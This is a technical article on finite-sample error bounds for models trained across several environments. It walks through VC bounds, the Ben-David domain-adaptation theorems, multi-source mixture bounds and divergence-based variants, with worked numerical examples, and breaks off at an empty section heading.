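# Finite-sample error bounds for models trained across several environments, and the term that more data does not remove

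## What do these bounds measure, and which errors shrink with more data?

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee on how often, or how badly, a trained model will err on data outside its training set. Statistical learning theory, the field that proves such bounds, began with the case where new data come from the same source as the training data. In practice, new data often come from a different source. For example, a diagnostic model built at one hospital may be used at another with different scanners and patients. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes a spam filter that is trained on a user's office mail and then flags many of the same user's personal messages as spam.

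Bounds for this situation are sums of several terms. Some shrink towards zero as the training set grows, but usually at least one does not, however many records come from the first hospital. To explain that remaining term, we start with the ordinary bound, which assumes no change of source.

### Definitions

An environment is a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels. It determines how often each input occurs and how likely each label is given the input. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) lists location, time and experimental conditions among the ways environments can differ. Many papers call an environment a "domain". The test environment, or target, is the one in which people use and judge the trained model.

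The risk of a model in an environment is its expected loss there. For classification, the loss is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the error rate. The environment's data distribution is unknown, so a learner estimates the risk with the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the examples it has.

The hypothesis class is the set of models the learner may choose from, such as all linear classifiers on ten measurements. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the model in the class with the lowest average loss on the training data, pooled if there are several environments. The excess risk of a model is its risk minus the lowest risk that any model in the class reaches in the same environment. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) explain in *Understanding Machine Learning* that no algorithm can be guaranteed to match the best conceivable predictor without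 prior assumptions about the distribution, so the goal is a model nearly as good as the best in the class.

The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. With k input measurements, linear classifiers have VC dimension k + 1. In general, the number of parameters does not determine the VC dimension. Redko and colleagues mention a family of sine functions with one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

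### The bound for one environment

Take a single model, fixed in advance. Its average loss on n independent examples misses its risk by something of order 1/√n, for the same reason that an opinion poll misses the true share of votes. ERM complicates this, because it chooses the model after looking at the data and may choose one that was merely lucky on that sample. The guarantee therefore has to hold for every model in the class at once, and the VC dimension enters as the price. In the version that Redko and colleagues state, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every classifier h in a class of VC dimension d satisfies

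R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (4/n) · (d · ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) ),

where R is the risk, R̂ the empirical risk and e ≈ 2.718.

For example, a linear classifier on ten measurements has d = 11. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.198, so a training error of 5% guarantees an error rate of at most about 25%. With a million examples, the term is 0.024. This hundredfold increase in data shrinks the term about eightfold, rather than the tenfold of a pure square-root rate, because the formula also contains a logarithm.

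A bound on the excess risk follows in one line. Suppose the empirical risk of every model lies within ε of its risk. Write ĥ for the model that ERM returns and h* for the best model in the class. Then

R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ R̂(h*) + ε ≤ R(h*) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk of all, h* included.

No learner can do much better than the square-root rate unless the class contains a nearly perfect model. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) constructs a learner whose excess risk is, up to a constant, √(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n, where L* is the risk of the best model in the class. For every learner, there is a class and a distribution on which the excess risk has a lower bound of the same form. If L* is zero, the excess falls like d/n, and if L* stays above some fixed level, it falls like √(d/n). The constant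 in the theorem is 7·10⁸, so the result settles the rate but gives no usable figure at realistic sample sizes. Plain ERM comes close to this optimum but loses a factor of √ln(1/L*), as *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) showed. Any other learner that must return a model from the class also loses this factor.

For a single environment, the theory is nearly complete. Only sampling error keeps the learner from finding the best model in its class, and that error shrinks toward zero at a known rate as data is added.

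### Four sources of error in a new environment

Now let the learner have n examples from each of E training environments and let T be the test environment. Four models matter:

- ĥ, which ERM returns from the actual data;
- h_E, which ERM would return with unlimited examples from the same E environments;
- h_∞, which it would return with unlimited environments as well, all drawn in the same way as the first E (theorists call the distribution that they come from a meta-distribution);
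- h_T, the best model in the class for the test environment.

The risk of the trained model in the test environment splits exactly into four parts:

R_T(ĥ) = R_T(h_T) + [R_T(ĥ) − R_T(h_E)] + [R_T(h_E) − R_T(h_∞)] + [R_T(h_∞) − R_T(h_T)].

R_T(h_T) is the best error the class can reach in the test environment. Only a richer class or better input measurements can lower it. The first bracket is sampling error within environments, which shrinks as n grows, provided one model is best across the training environments. If two models tie for best in training but differ in the test environment, more examples will not help choose between them.

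The second bracket is sampling error across environments, which shrinks as E grows. Three hospitals are a small sample of hospitals, however many patients each has. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, prove a bound that treats the two kinds of sampling separately. For typical classes, it falls like 1/√(nE) + 1/√E. With E fixed, the second term does not change as n increases.

The third bracket is the shift from training to test. Even the model that is best on average over all training-type environments may be the wrong model for T. Neither n nor E affects this shift. The excess risk that Li and colleagues bound does not include it, because they compare ERM with the best single model for the average environment rather than with the best model for each environment.

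The residual is the part of a bound on test-environment error that remains as the number of training samples goes to infinity. If only n grows, the residual includes three of the four sources of error: the best reachable error, the sampling error across environments and the shift. If E grows too, the sampling error across environments also disappears. Many bounds take the training environments as given and assume no meta-distribution. In those bounds h_∞ is undefined, and the last two brackets merge into R_T(h_E) − R_T(h_T).

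Published bounds divide the total error differently. The best-known bound, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*, includes the training-environment error as a term that more data does not remove, along with a divergence between the two environments' inputs and the joint error λ of the best single model for both. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) uses three parts: the training error in the training environment nearest to the test environment, the gap between training error and risk there, and the change in risk from that environment to the test one. Only the gap is a sampling error. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) divides the error by stage of failure: the model may fit its training environments badly, its internal representation may fail to separate the classes in the test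 environment, there may be no single classifier that works for both the training and test environments, or training may miss one that does. This split is useful for diagnosis, but it does not account for sample size, so it does not indicate whether more data would help.

*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) gives a bound with the same general form. One term falls like 1/√(nE), another roughly like d/n, and a third consists of distances between the training and test distributions. Zheng writes that "there is nothing we can do about this term", since the learner sees no data from the test environment. The proof appears to need a correction, because it assumes that one shared model can match the training loss of models fitted separately to each environment. This assumption fails if, for example, two environments have the same inputs but every label is 1 in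 the first and 0 in the second. Separate models then make no errors, while any shared classifier errs on half of the pooled data. The shared model's training loss should therefore stay in the bound as another constant term.

### A linear example

The following example is small enough to calculate every part. It adapts one from Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis. Let X1 be standard normal and let

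Y = X1 + U,  X2 = aY + V,

where U and V are independent noise terms with variance 1. The task is to predict Y from X1 and X2 with a linear function and squared loss. One can think of Y as the severity of an illness, X1 as a cause of it, and X2 as the reading of an instrument whose scale a depends on the hospital. Only a differs between environments.

Suppose a is close to 1 in all training environments. Then X1 differs from Y by U, and X2 differs from Y by V. Both are equally noisy estimates of Y, so the best linear predictor averages them, and pooled least squares approaches (X1 + X2)/2 as the data grow. Its error is (U − V)/2, with mean square 0.5. In their original version, Arjovsky and colleagues varied the noise instead of the slope and found the same coefficients of one half when the variance is 1.

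In a test environment with slope a, substitution gives

Y − (X1 + X2)/2 = ½ · [ (1 − a)X1 + (2 − a)U − V ],

and so a mean squared error of ((1 − a)² + (2 − a)² + 1)/4. The best predictor for a known slope is (X1 + aX2)/(1 + a²), with error 1/(1 + a²). Using X1 alone gives error 1 everywhere.

| Test slope a | Pooled predictor (X1 + X2)/2 | X1 alone | Best linear predictor for that slope |
|---|---|---|---|
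| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

At a = −1 the pooled predictor has error 3.5, which is worse than the error of 2, the variance of Y, from predicting zero for every patient. This environment is no harder than the training ones, since (X1 − X2)/2 reaches error 0.5 there, just as (X1 + X2)/2 does at a = 1. The best reachable error is therefore 0.5, and the remaining 3 is excess risk.

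More samples barely change this. For N pooled examples, all with slope exactly 1, the expected error of least squares is 0.5 + 1/(N − 3) in the training environment and 3.5 + 2/(N − 3) at a = −1. Going from 103 examples to 1,003 lowers the first error from 0.51 to 0.501 and the second from 3.52 to 3.502. The sampling part falls like 1/N here, faster than the square-root rate, because the setting is linear regression with well-behaved noise. Held-out data from the training hospitals would measure only the first error, so the model would look excellent and still slightly improving.

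The remaining source of error is the sampling of environments. Suppose each training environment has slope 0.9 or 1.1 with equal chance. A learner with unlimited data from one such environment has a test error at a = −1 of 3.38 if the slope was 0.9 and 3.58 if it was 1.1. With many environments of both kinds, the error settles at 3.46. Sampling across environments therefore contributes −0.08 or +0.12, and the shift contributes 2.96. The sampling contribution can be negative because the learner minimises error in the training environments, and a chance draw of environments can move the model in a direction that lowers error elsewhere. Similarly, the second row of the table shows that at a = 1.5 the pooled predictor has a lower error than it did in training, although it is no longer the best available.

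The predictor X1 would have avoided the failure, but its pooled training error is 1, twice that of the pooled predictor. Dropping X2 is not always wise, though, because the pooled predictor beats X1 for every test slope between about 0.38 and 2.62. The choice depends on how far the test environment may lie from the training ones, which cannot be determined from pooled training data.

### With and without data from the test environment

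The guarantee a bound can give depends on how much data the learner has from the test environment. In domain generalisation it has none. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as generalisation at two levels, from examples to the environment they came from and from known environments to unseen ones. In domain adaptation the learner has some test-environment data, often unlabelled inputs and sometimes a few labels. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a new e-mail user who has started to mark a few messages as spam.

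The two settings also differ in what the theory bounds. An adaptation bound concerns the risk in one particular test environment. In domain generalisation that environment is unknown, so a theorem has to specify which environments it covers, and authors choose differently. Li and colleagues bound the average risk over new environments. Arjovsky takes the worst case over a family of environments. In the linear example, if a may be any number, X1 is the only linear predictor with a finite worst-case error. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, ask for an error below a chosen threshold in all but a small fraction of environments. The difference between this guarantee and a bound on the average matters to a hospital deciding whether to adopt a model. As they point out, an average error of 0.25 could mean no errors in three quarters of the environments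 and an error on every prediction in the rest.

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* that the first formulation of domain generalisation, from 2011, let the predictor use unlabelled inputs from the test environment, and that most later work dropped this. In their ordering, the lowest achievable risk with partial information about the environment is no higher than with no information and no lower than with full knowledge. In the linear example, if test slopes are 1 and −1 equally often, the best single linear predictor is X1, with error 1, while a predictor that knows the slope has error 0.5 in both environments.

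In this example, a learner that knew the two equations could estimate the slope a from unlabelled data. The covariance of X1 and X2 equals a, so the learner could compute it from the new hospital's inputs and switch to (X1 − X2)/2 when the estimate was near −1. A learner that didn't know the equations could tell from the same inputs that something had changed, but not how to adjust its predictions.

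## How is an error bound for a shifted test environment derived?

The derivation starts with one training environment S, a test environment T and a classifier h that labels every input 0 or 1. The learner can use labelled data from S to estimate R_S(h), the risk of h in S. A bound for T therefore has to limit R_T(h), the risk in T, by R_S(h) plus a measure of how much the two environments differ. Ben-David and colleagues derive two such bounds, one from a general-purpose distance between distributions and one from a distance tailored to the hypothesis class. Most later work keeps the second derivation but replaces the distance.

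The proofs compare classifiers with each other as well as with the labels. R_S(h, g) denotes the average of |h − g| over inputs from S, and R_T(h, g) the same average over inputs from T. For two classifiers, this is the share of inputs on which they disagree. If f_S(x) and f_T(x) are the probabilities of label 1 for input x in S and in T, then the errors of h are R_S(h) = R_S(h, f_S) and R_T(h) = R_T(h, f_T).

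### A first bound from total variation

Theorem 1 of Ben-David and colleagues comes from adding and subtracting one quantity, the risk that h would have if the inputs of S carried the labels of T:

R_T(h) = R_S(h) + [R_S(h, f_T) − R_S(h, f_S)] + [R_T(h, f_T) − R_S(h, f_T)].

In the first bracket only the labels change, so it is at most the average of |f_S − f_T| over inputs from S. In the second bracket only the inputs change. The total variation distance TV(S, T) limits this bracket. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two environments assign to the same set of inputs. The theorem reads

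R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + 2·TV(S, T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| },

where E_S and E_T are averages over inputs from S and T. The minimum appears because the proof works equally well if the inputs of T carry the labels of S. The factor 2 comes from the way the authors define the distance, and the proof does not need it. Since |h − f_T| lies between 0 and 1, the second bracket cannot exceed TV(S, T) itself.

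Total variation is too coarse here because it takes the largest difference in probability over all sets of inputs, including sets unrelated to any classifier in the class. *Beyond H-Divergence* (Shui, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two interleaved grids. The training inputs are 0.01, 0.03, ..., 0.99 and the test inputs are 0, 0.02, ..., 1, all equally likely within their environment. The two environments share no input, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, and Theorem 1 is vacuous. But if the class contains only cut-offs (label 1 below some value, label 0 above it), every cut-off splits the two grids in almost the same proportions.

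It is also impossible to estimate total variation from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Suppose two hospitals have the same continuous distribution of some measurement, and each supplies a thousand readings. No value occurs twice, so the set of the first hospital's readings has frequency 1 in the first sample and 0 in the second. The estimated distance is therefore 1, although the true distance is 0. A million readings from each hospital would give the same result.

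### A distance fitted to the hypothesis class

A better distance would look only at sets of inputs on which a classifier in the class can go wrong. The learner doesn't know these sets, because they depend on the test labels. It does know on which inputs two classifiers of the class disagree. Ben-David and colleagues write HΔH for the collection of all such disagreements (H is the class and Δ the symbol for the difference between two sets). The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest difference between the two environments in how often two models of the class disagree:

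div(S, T) = 2 · max |R_S(h, h′) − R_T(h, h′)|, over all h and h′ in the class.

It follows at once that the disagreement rate of any two classifiers in the class changes by at most ½·div(S, T) between the environments.

In the grid example, two cut-offs disagree on the inputs in an interval. The interval where the fractions of training and test inputs differ most runs from 0.01 to 0.99. It contains all 50 training inputs and 49 of the 51 test inputs, so the fractions differ by 2/51 and ½·div(S, T) is about 0.04, compared with a total variation distance of 1. A class with more varied disagreements would have a larger divergence on the same data. If its disagreements could pick out every second grid point, ½·div(S, T) would also be 1.

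The divergence concerns inputs only. For the labels, Ben-David and colleagues use the joint error

λ = min [R_S(h) + R_T(h)], over all h in the class,

and write h* for the classifier that attains the minimum. A large λ means that no single classifier in the class suits both environments. This can happen because the labels follow different rules in S and T. It can also happen when the rule is the same and the class is too poor to express it, so λ is not a pure measure of label shift.

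### The proof of Theorem 2

The main bound takes four lines:

1. R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + R_T(h, h*)
2. ≤ R_T(h*) + R_S(h, h*) + ½·div(S, T)
3. ≤ R_T(h*) + R_S(h) + R_S(h*) + ½·div(S, T)
4. = R_S(h) + ½·div(S, T) + λ.

Line 1 applies the triangle inequality in the test environment. Where h is wrong, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so the bound includes R_T(h*), the test part of the joint error. Line 2 replaces the disagreement rate in T with the rate in S, which adds at most ½·div(S, T) by the definition of the divergence. Line 3 applies the triangle inequality again in the training environment. Where h and h* disagree, at least one of them is wrong, which adds R_S(h*), the training part of the joint error. Line 4 combines the two parts into λ.

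No line refers to a sample, so both constants are there before anyone draws any data. Sampling error enters when the learner replaces the divergence by an estimate from m′ unlabelled inputs per environment. In the published theorem this adds

4·√( (2d · ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ ),

where d is the VC dimension of the class. The 2 in front of d is there because pairs of classifiers produce more patterns than single ones. If the class can label a sample in K ways, pairs can disagree on it in at most K² ways, and the logarithm of K² is twice that of K. The 4 is larger than necessary. It belongs to the estimate of the whole divergence, whereas the bound uses only half of it, so 2 would do. For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 inputs from each environment, this changes the term from 0.57 to 0.28.

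Suppose the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the test inputs are uniform between 0.2 and 1.2. The correct cut-off is 0.5 in training and 0.6 in the test environment. A learner with plenty of training data picks 0.5, which gives a training error of 0 and a test error of 0.1. The joint error is 0.1, because the training and test errors sum to 0.1 for any cut-off between 0.5 and 0.6. Half the divergence is 0.2, since the interval from 0 to 0.2 holds a fifth of the training inputs and no test inputs. Theorem 2 therefore bounds the test error by 0.3, and Theorem 1 bounds it by 0.5. The gap between 0.3 and the true error of 0.1 comes entirely from line 2. The learner's cut-off and h* disagree only between 0.5 and 0.6, where the two environments have the same density, but the divergence covers every pair of classifiers in the class.

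Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, tightens lines 2 and 3. Line 2 needs only pairs that include the trained classifier h, and only the case in which disagreement is higher in the test environment. A distance with these two restrictions never exceeds ½·div(S, T). For line 3, if the learner trains h so that its disagreement with every f in the class is at most f's own training error plus a small ε, then R_S(h, h*) is at most R_S(h*) + ε, and the term R_S(h) drops out of the bound. Known algorithms can find such an h, though it may randomise its answers. When the environments are identical and the best classifier in the class errs at rate r, the older bound guarantees an error of at most 3r for a classifier that matches the best training error, and the new bound guarantees at most 2r for h.

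Both versions include the joint error. Stavropoulos also warns against lowering the distance by reweighting the training data until its inputs resemble those of T. Reweighting changes the joint error too, possibly by a lot, and nobody can measure that change without test labels.

### Several training environments

The learner now has N labelled examples from E training environments, with a fraction β_j from environment j. It minimises a weighted training error R̂_α, in which environment j has weight α_j and the weights add up to 1. This error is the sample estimate of the corresponding weighted risk R_α. The classifier ĥ minimises R̂_α, and h_T is the best classifier in the test environment.

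Theorems 4 and 5 bound the excess risk of ĥ in T, and they share one argument. Suppose R̂_α lies within s of R_α for every classifier in the class, and R_α lies within c of R_T. Then

R_T(ĥ) ≤ R_α(ĥ) + c ≤ R̂_α(ĥ) + s + c ≤ R̂_α(h_T) + s + c ≤ R_α(h_T) + 2s + c ≤ R_T(h_T) + 2s + 2c.

This is the one-environment argument for ERM with a change of environment at the start and another at the end, so the term c for changing environments appears twice in the bound. More data reduces s but not c.

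The two theorems differ in how they compute c. Theorem 4 applies the reasoning of Theorem 2 to each training environment separately and averages the results. With λ_j for the joint error of environment j and T, the residual is

Σ α_j · (2λ_j + div(j, T)).

Theorem 5 treats the weighted mixture of all training environments as one environment. Its joint error is γ = min [R_T(h) + R_α(h)] over the class, and the residual is

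2γ + div(mixture, T).

Either residual can be the smaller one. The divergence of the mixture from T is at most the average of the separate divergences, because differences in opposite directions can cancel. But the joint error of the mixture is at least the average of the separate joint errors, because one classifier has to suit all the training environments at once. The mixture version is tighter exactly when the reduction in divergence is more than twice the increase in joint error.

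The bound in Theorem 5 can be much tighter than the one in Theorem 4. Suppose one training hospital has patients with ages uniform from 0 to 50, another has patients with ages uniform from 50 to 100, and the test hospital has both groups in equal numbers. The same age cut-off gives the correct label at every hospital, and the class contains all cut-offs. Each training hospital has divergence 1 from the test hospital, since its age range includes all of its own patients but only half of the test hospital's. The residual in Theorem 4 is therefore 1, which makes the bound vacuous. With equal weights, the mixture of the two training hospitals has exactly the age distribution of the test hospital, so the residual in Theorem 5 is 0.

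The separate version can also give the smaller residual. Suppose that low and high readings of some blood value both indicate illness, that middle readings indicate health, and that the class consists of single cut-offs in either direction. Hospital A has 90% middle and 10% low readings, hospital B has 90% middle and 10% high readings, and the test clinic has only middle readings. One cut-off separates low from middle and another separates middle from high, so λ_A and λ_B are both 0. Each divergence is 0.2, so Theorem 4 gives a residual of 0.20. But no single cut-off classifies all three groups correctly. The best one misclassifies 5% of the equal mixture, so γ is 0.05. The mixture's divergence from the clinic is still 0.2, because two cut-offs can disagree on exactly the low and high readings. Theorem 5 therefore gives a residual of 2 · 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.30.

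In both examples we knew the test environment. A learner would need at least unlabelled test inputs to find weights that bring the mixture close to T, and labels to check γ. The theorems also assume fixed weights, so the bound needs a larger sampling term if the learner tunes the weights on the same labelled sample.

### The mixture bound in numbers

As the main text of the article states it, Theorem 5 says that with probability at least 1 − δ

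R_T(ĥ) ≤ R_T(h_T) + 4·√( (Σ α_j²/β_j) · (d · ln(2N) + ln(1/δ)) / (2N) ) + 2γ + div(mixture, T).

The table uses the joint error of 0.05 and the divergence of 0.2 from the clinic example, with a class of VC dimension 10 and δ = 0.05. If the weights are proportional to the sample sizes, the sum Σ α_j²/β_j equals 1, its lowest possible value. The proof in the article's appendix gives a larger sampling term than the main text, so the last column shows the bound with the larger term.

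| Labelled examples N | Sampling term | Residual | Bound on excess risk | Bound with the appendix's sampling term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.286 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.034 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The sampling term falls below the residual at about 9,000 examples. Starting from a million examples, adding unlimited data would lower the bound by 0.034, while halving the joint error would lower it by 0.05. The choice between the two versions of the sampling term matters at 10,000 examples but hardly at all at 100 million.

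Weights that are not proportional to the sample sizes make the sampling term larger. If one environment supplies 90% of the examples and another 10%, equal weights raise Σ α_j²/β_j from 1 to 2.78 and the sampling term by two thirds. With 10,000 examples, equal weights improve the bound only if they lower the residual by more than 0.19. With a million examples, a reduction of 0.023 is enough. Choosing weights that make the training mixture resemble the test environment therefore becomes more useful as the amount of data grows.

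Part of the 0.30 comes from the second change of environment in the proof. If we compare ĥ with h*, the best joint classifier, instead of h_T, we don't need that change, and the same figures give a residual of 2γ + ½·div(mixture, T) = 0.20.

### The same structure with other distances

Most later bounds, like Theorem 2, add together the training error, a distance, and a term for the labels. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) calls this the usual pattern and notes that most of these distances cover only the inputs. A table in the survey by Redko and colleagues marks 16 of 24 groups of bounds as containing a term that cannot be estimated. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) traces the term λ to the proof strategy these bounds share and calls it "widely recognized as loose and non-estimable".

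A distance between input distributions can be estimated without labels from T, but it leaves a separate label term such as λ in the bound. If the distance compares the joint distributions of inputs and labels, the label term disappears because the distance already includes any change in the labels. Estimating this distance requires labelled data from T.

*Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extends the HΔH-divergence to other losses. It defines the **discrepancy** as the largest difference between two environments in the expected loss of one model measured against another, over all pairs of models in the class. For classification, the discrepancy equals ½·div(S, T). It can be estimated from unlabelled samples of size m, with an error that shrinks at a rate of √(ln m/m) if the loss is bounded and the class is not too complex. The error bound also requires the loss to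 obey the triangle inequality. Squared loss does not, because the loss between the predictions 0 and 2 is 4, while the losses between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2.

They also change the label term. Let h_S be the best model in the class for S. Their Theorem 8 states

R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h_T) + R_S(h, h_S) + disc(S, T) + R_S(h_S, h_T).

The proof uses h_T where Theorem 2 uses h*. It applies the triangle inequality in T, then replaces the disagreement between h and h_T in T with their disagreement in S plus the discrepancy. A second triangle inequality splits the disagreement in S into one term for h and h_S and another for h_S and h_T. If one model is best in both environments and has a 10% error rate in each, this result bounds its error in T by 0.10 plus the discrepancy, while Theorem 2 bounds it by 0.30 plus the discrepancy. The advantage can vanish when h_S and h_T differ widely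 on training inputs, and Stavropoulos describes the two lines of results as incomparable.

Estimating a discrepancy takes few samples but may take a lot of computation, because finding the pair of classifiers whose disagreement differs most between the two sets of inputs is a hard optimisation problem, even for linear classifiers. Practical estimates therefore use a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart. This gives a lower bound on the divergence, but the theorem requires an upper bound.

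An **f-divergence** averages a convex function of the ratio between two probability densities. The best-known example is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds for a family of f-divergences. These bounds compare joint distributions of inputs and labels, so they contain no λ. For a loss between 0 and 1, the risk in T exceeds the risk in S by at most √(KL(S‖T)/2). This KL divergence is infinite if the training data contain cases that never occur in the test environment.

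Suppose some event occurs in 60% of training records and 1% of test records, and the environments are otherwise identical. A model's risk can then change by at most 0.59, which is the total variation distance. The formulas of Liu and colleagues give 1.02 for KL, which is vacuous, 0.77 for the squared Hellinger distance and 0.71 for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They prove that the total variation bound is always at least as tight as the others, so the remaining reason to prefer another divergence is that it may be easier to calculate or to minimise in training. Like total variation, the other divergences compare the distributions over every possible event. Ben-David and colleagues point out that, without assumptions on the distributions, finite samples don't give accurate estimates of KL either.

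Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, restrict f-divergences to the class, much as the HΔH-divergence restricts total variation. Only the loss between h and other models in the class may serve to distinguish the environments. For KL and a loss between 0 and 1 they obtain

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √(2·KL_h(T‖S)) + λ,

where KL_h never exceeds the ordinary KL divergence of the test inputs from the training inputs. Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate it, but λ is back. The square root also makes small divergences expensive, since a KL_h of 0.02 adds 0.2 to the bound. As Wang and Mao note, λ can be very pessimistic when the relation between inputs and labels changes. It can make way for the smaller of two cross-errors: the error of the training environment's labelling rule in T, or that of T's rule in the training environment. Either one still depends on the test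 labels.

The **Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares each environment with the equal mixture of the two, so it stays finite even when they have no inputs in common. Shui and colleagues bound the test risk by the training risk plus √(JS(S, T)/2) for a loss between 0 and 1. The printed constant is too small. If the two environments share no inputs and a model is always right in S and always wrong in T, the divergence is 1 on their scale, so the formula limits the test error to 0.71, but the actual error is 1. Applying the KL bound from S to the mixture and again from the mixture to T gives √(2·JS(S, T)) in natural logarithms. Liu and colleagues have the same constant.

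Their split of the divergence into an input part and a label part is still useful. Under covariate shift the label part is zero, and the input part alone bounds the change in risk. Otherwise one has to compare the labels of identical inputs in both environments, and identical inputs hardly ever occur with continuous measurements. They also split the divergence into a change in label frequencies and a change in the inputs within each label. This is easier to work with because there are only a few labels, although the model's own predictions have to stand in for the test labels. The grid example shows the drawback of comparing all events. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two grids is at its maximum, while half the HΔH-divergence for cut-offs is 0.04.

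The **Wasserstein distance** is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the f-divergences, it is small for the two grids, because each point has to move by only about 0.01. However, using it in a bound requires a loss that does not jump when an input moves slightly, which rules out the plain error rate. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) uses this distance in a bound with the structure of Theorem 5, a weighted average of training risks plus a multiple of the distance between T and a mixture. The distance to T cannot be measured in the training environments, although the paper presents the result as a link between an unseen environment and quantities that can.

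**Mutual information.** Some recent bounds replace the VC dimension as well as the distance. The mutual information I(W; Z_i) measures how much the trained parameters W reveal about the training example Z_i. It is zero if they are independent. For a loss between 0 and 1, Liu and colleagues bound the expected gap between test risk and average training loss by the average over all examples of

√( ½ · [ I(W; Z_i) + KL(S‖T) ] ).

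If the influence of each single example fades as the sample grows, I(W; Z_i) tends to zero and √(KL(S‖T)/2) remains.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) finds the same pattern for models that learn from many tasks and then adapt to a new one. The bound divides both the mutual information and the KL divergence between whole datasets by the total number of samples. With independent samples, the divergence between datasets grows in proportion to their size, so the division leaves the divergence of a single sample, which Liu calls a "persistent bias".

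*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (Dong, Gong and colleagues, 2024) assumes that environments come from a meta-distribution. It measures distance by I(Z; D), the information that a labelled example Z carries about the identity D of its environment. This is the sum of I(X; D), which measures the shift in inputs, and I(Y; D | X), which measures the shift in labels given the input. For a fixed model and a loss between 0 and 1, the probability that the risk in a new environment differs from the average risk by ε or more is at most √(2·I(Z; D))/(2ε).

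This condition is very strict. To guarantee a difference below 0.1 with 90% probability, I(Z; D) must not exceed 0.0002. Two equally likely hospitals reach this limit if they differ only in one yes-or-no feature that occurs in 49% of records at one and 51% at the other, yet no model's risk at either hospital could then differ from the average by more than 0.01. Dong and colleagues also give a version that uses only the input part of the distance, measured on a model's internal features. This version again includes a label term, equal to twice the lowest average risk that any function of those features can reach. The input part depends on test-environment data, for which they substitute data from the training environments.

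| Distance | What it compares | Main requirements | Can one estimate it? | Separate label term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (Theorem 1) | Inputs, over all sets | None on the class | Not for arbitrary distributions | Difference between labelling rules |
| HΔH-divergence, discrepancy (Mansour and colleagues) | Inputs, through disagreements within the class | Limited complexity; triangle inequality for the loss | Yes, from unlabelled inputs, but computation can be hard | λ, or the disagreement between h_S and h_T |
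| KL restricted to the class (Wang and Mao) | Inputs, through losses within the class | Bounded loss | Yes, from unlabelled inputs | λ |
| KL (Liu and colleagues) | Inputs and labels | Loss without heavy tails; no training cases that are impossible in T | Only with test labels and further assumptions | None |
| Jensen–Shannon (Shui and colleagues) | Inputs and labels | Bounded loss | Input part approximately; label part only with test labels | None |
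| Wasserstein (Liu and colleagues) | Inputs and labels | Loss that changes gradually; a distance between examples | Only with test labels | None |
| I(Z; D) (Dong and colleagues) | Inputs and labels across environments | A meta-distribution | Only with labelled data from many environments | None |

The 2025 paper on estimable bounds proposes an estimator for the shift in labels given the inputs. Any such estimator needs either labels from T or an assumption relating T's labels to those of S, because unlabelled inputs are compatible with every possible labelling.

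## Is the constant a real limit or an artefact of the proof?

An upper bound shows only that the error cannot exceed a certain value. In the cut-off example of the previous section, Theorem 2 bounded the test error by 0.3 when it was really 0.1, and more data would not have narrowed the gap. A constant in a bound may therefore reflect a real limit, or it may come from an unnecessarily loose step in the proof.

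For one known pair of training and test environments, with unlimited training data and a single best training classifier h_S, the excess risk of ERM in the test environment is exactly R_T(h_S) − R_T(h_T). This difference can be zero even when the constant in the bound is large. Showing that some constant is unavoidable requires a lower bound, which is a proof that every learner must fail in at least one environment that satisfies the assumptions.

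### Which assumptions are enough

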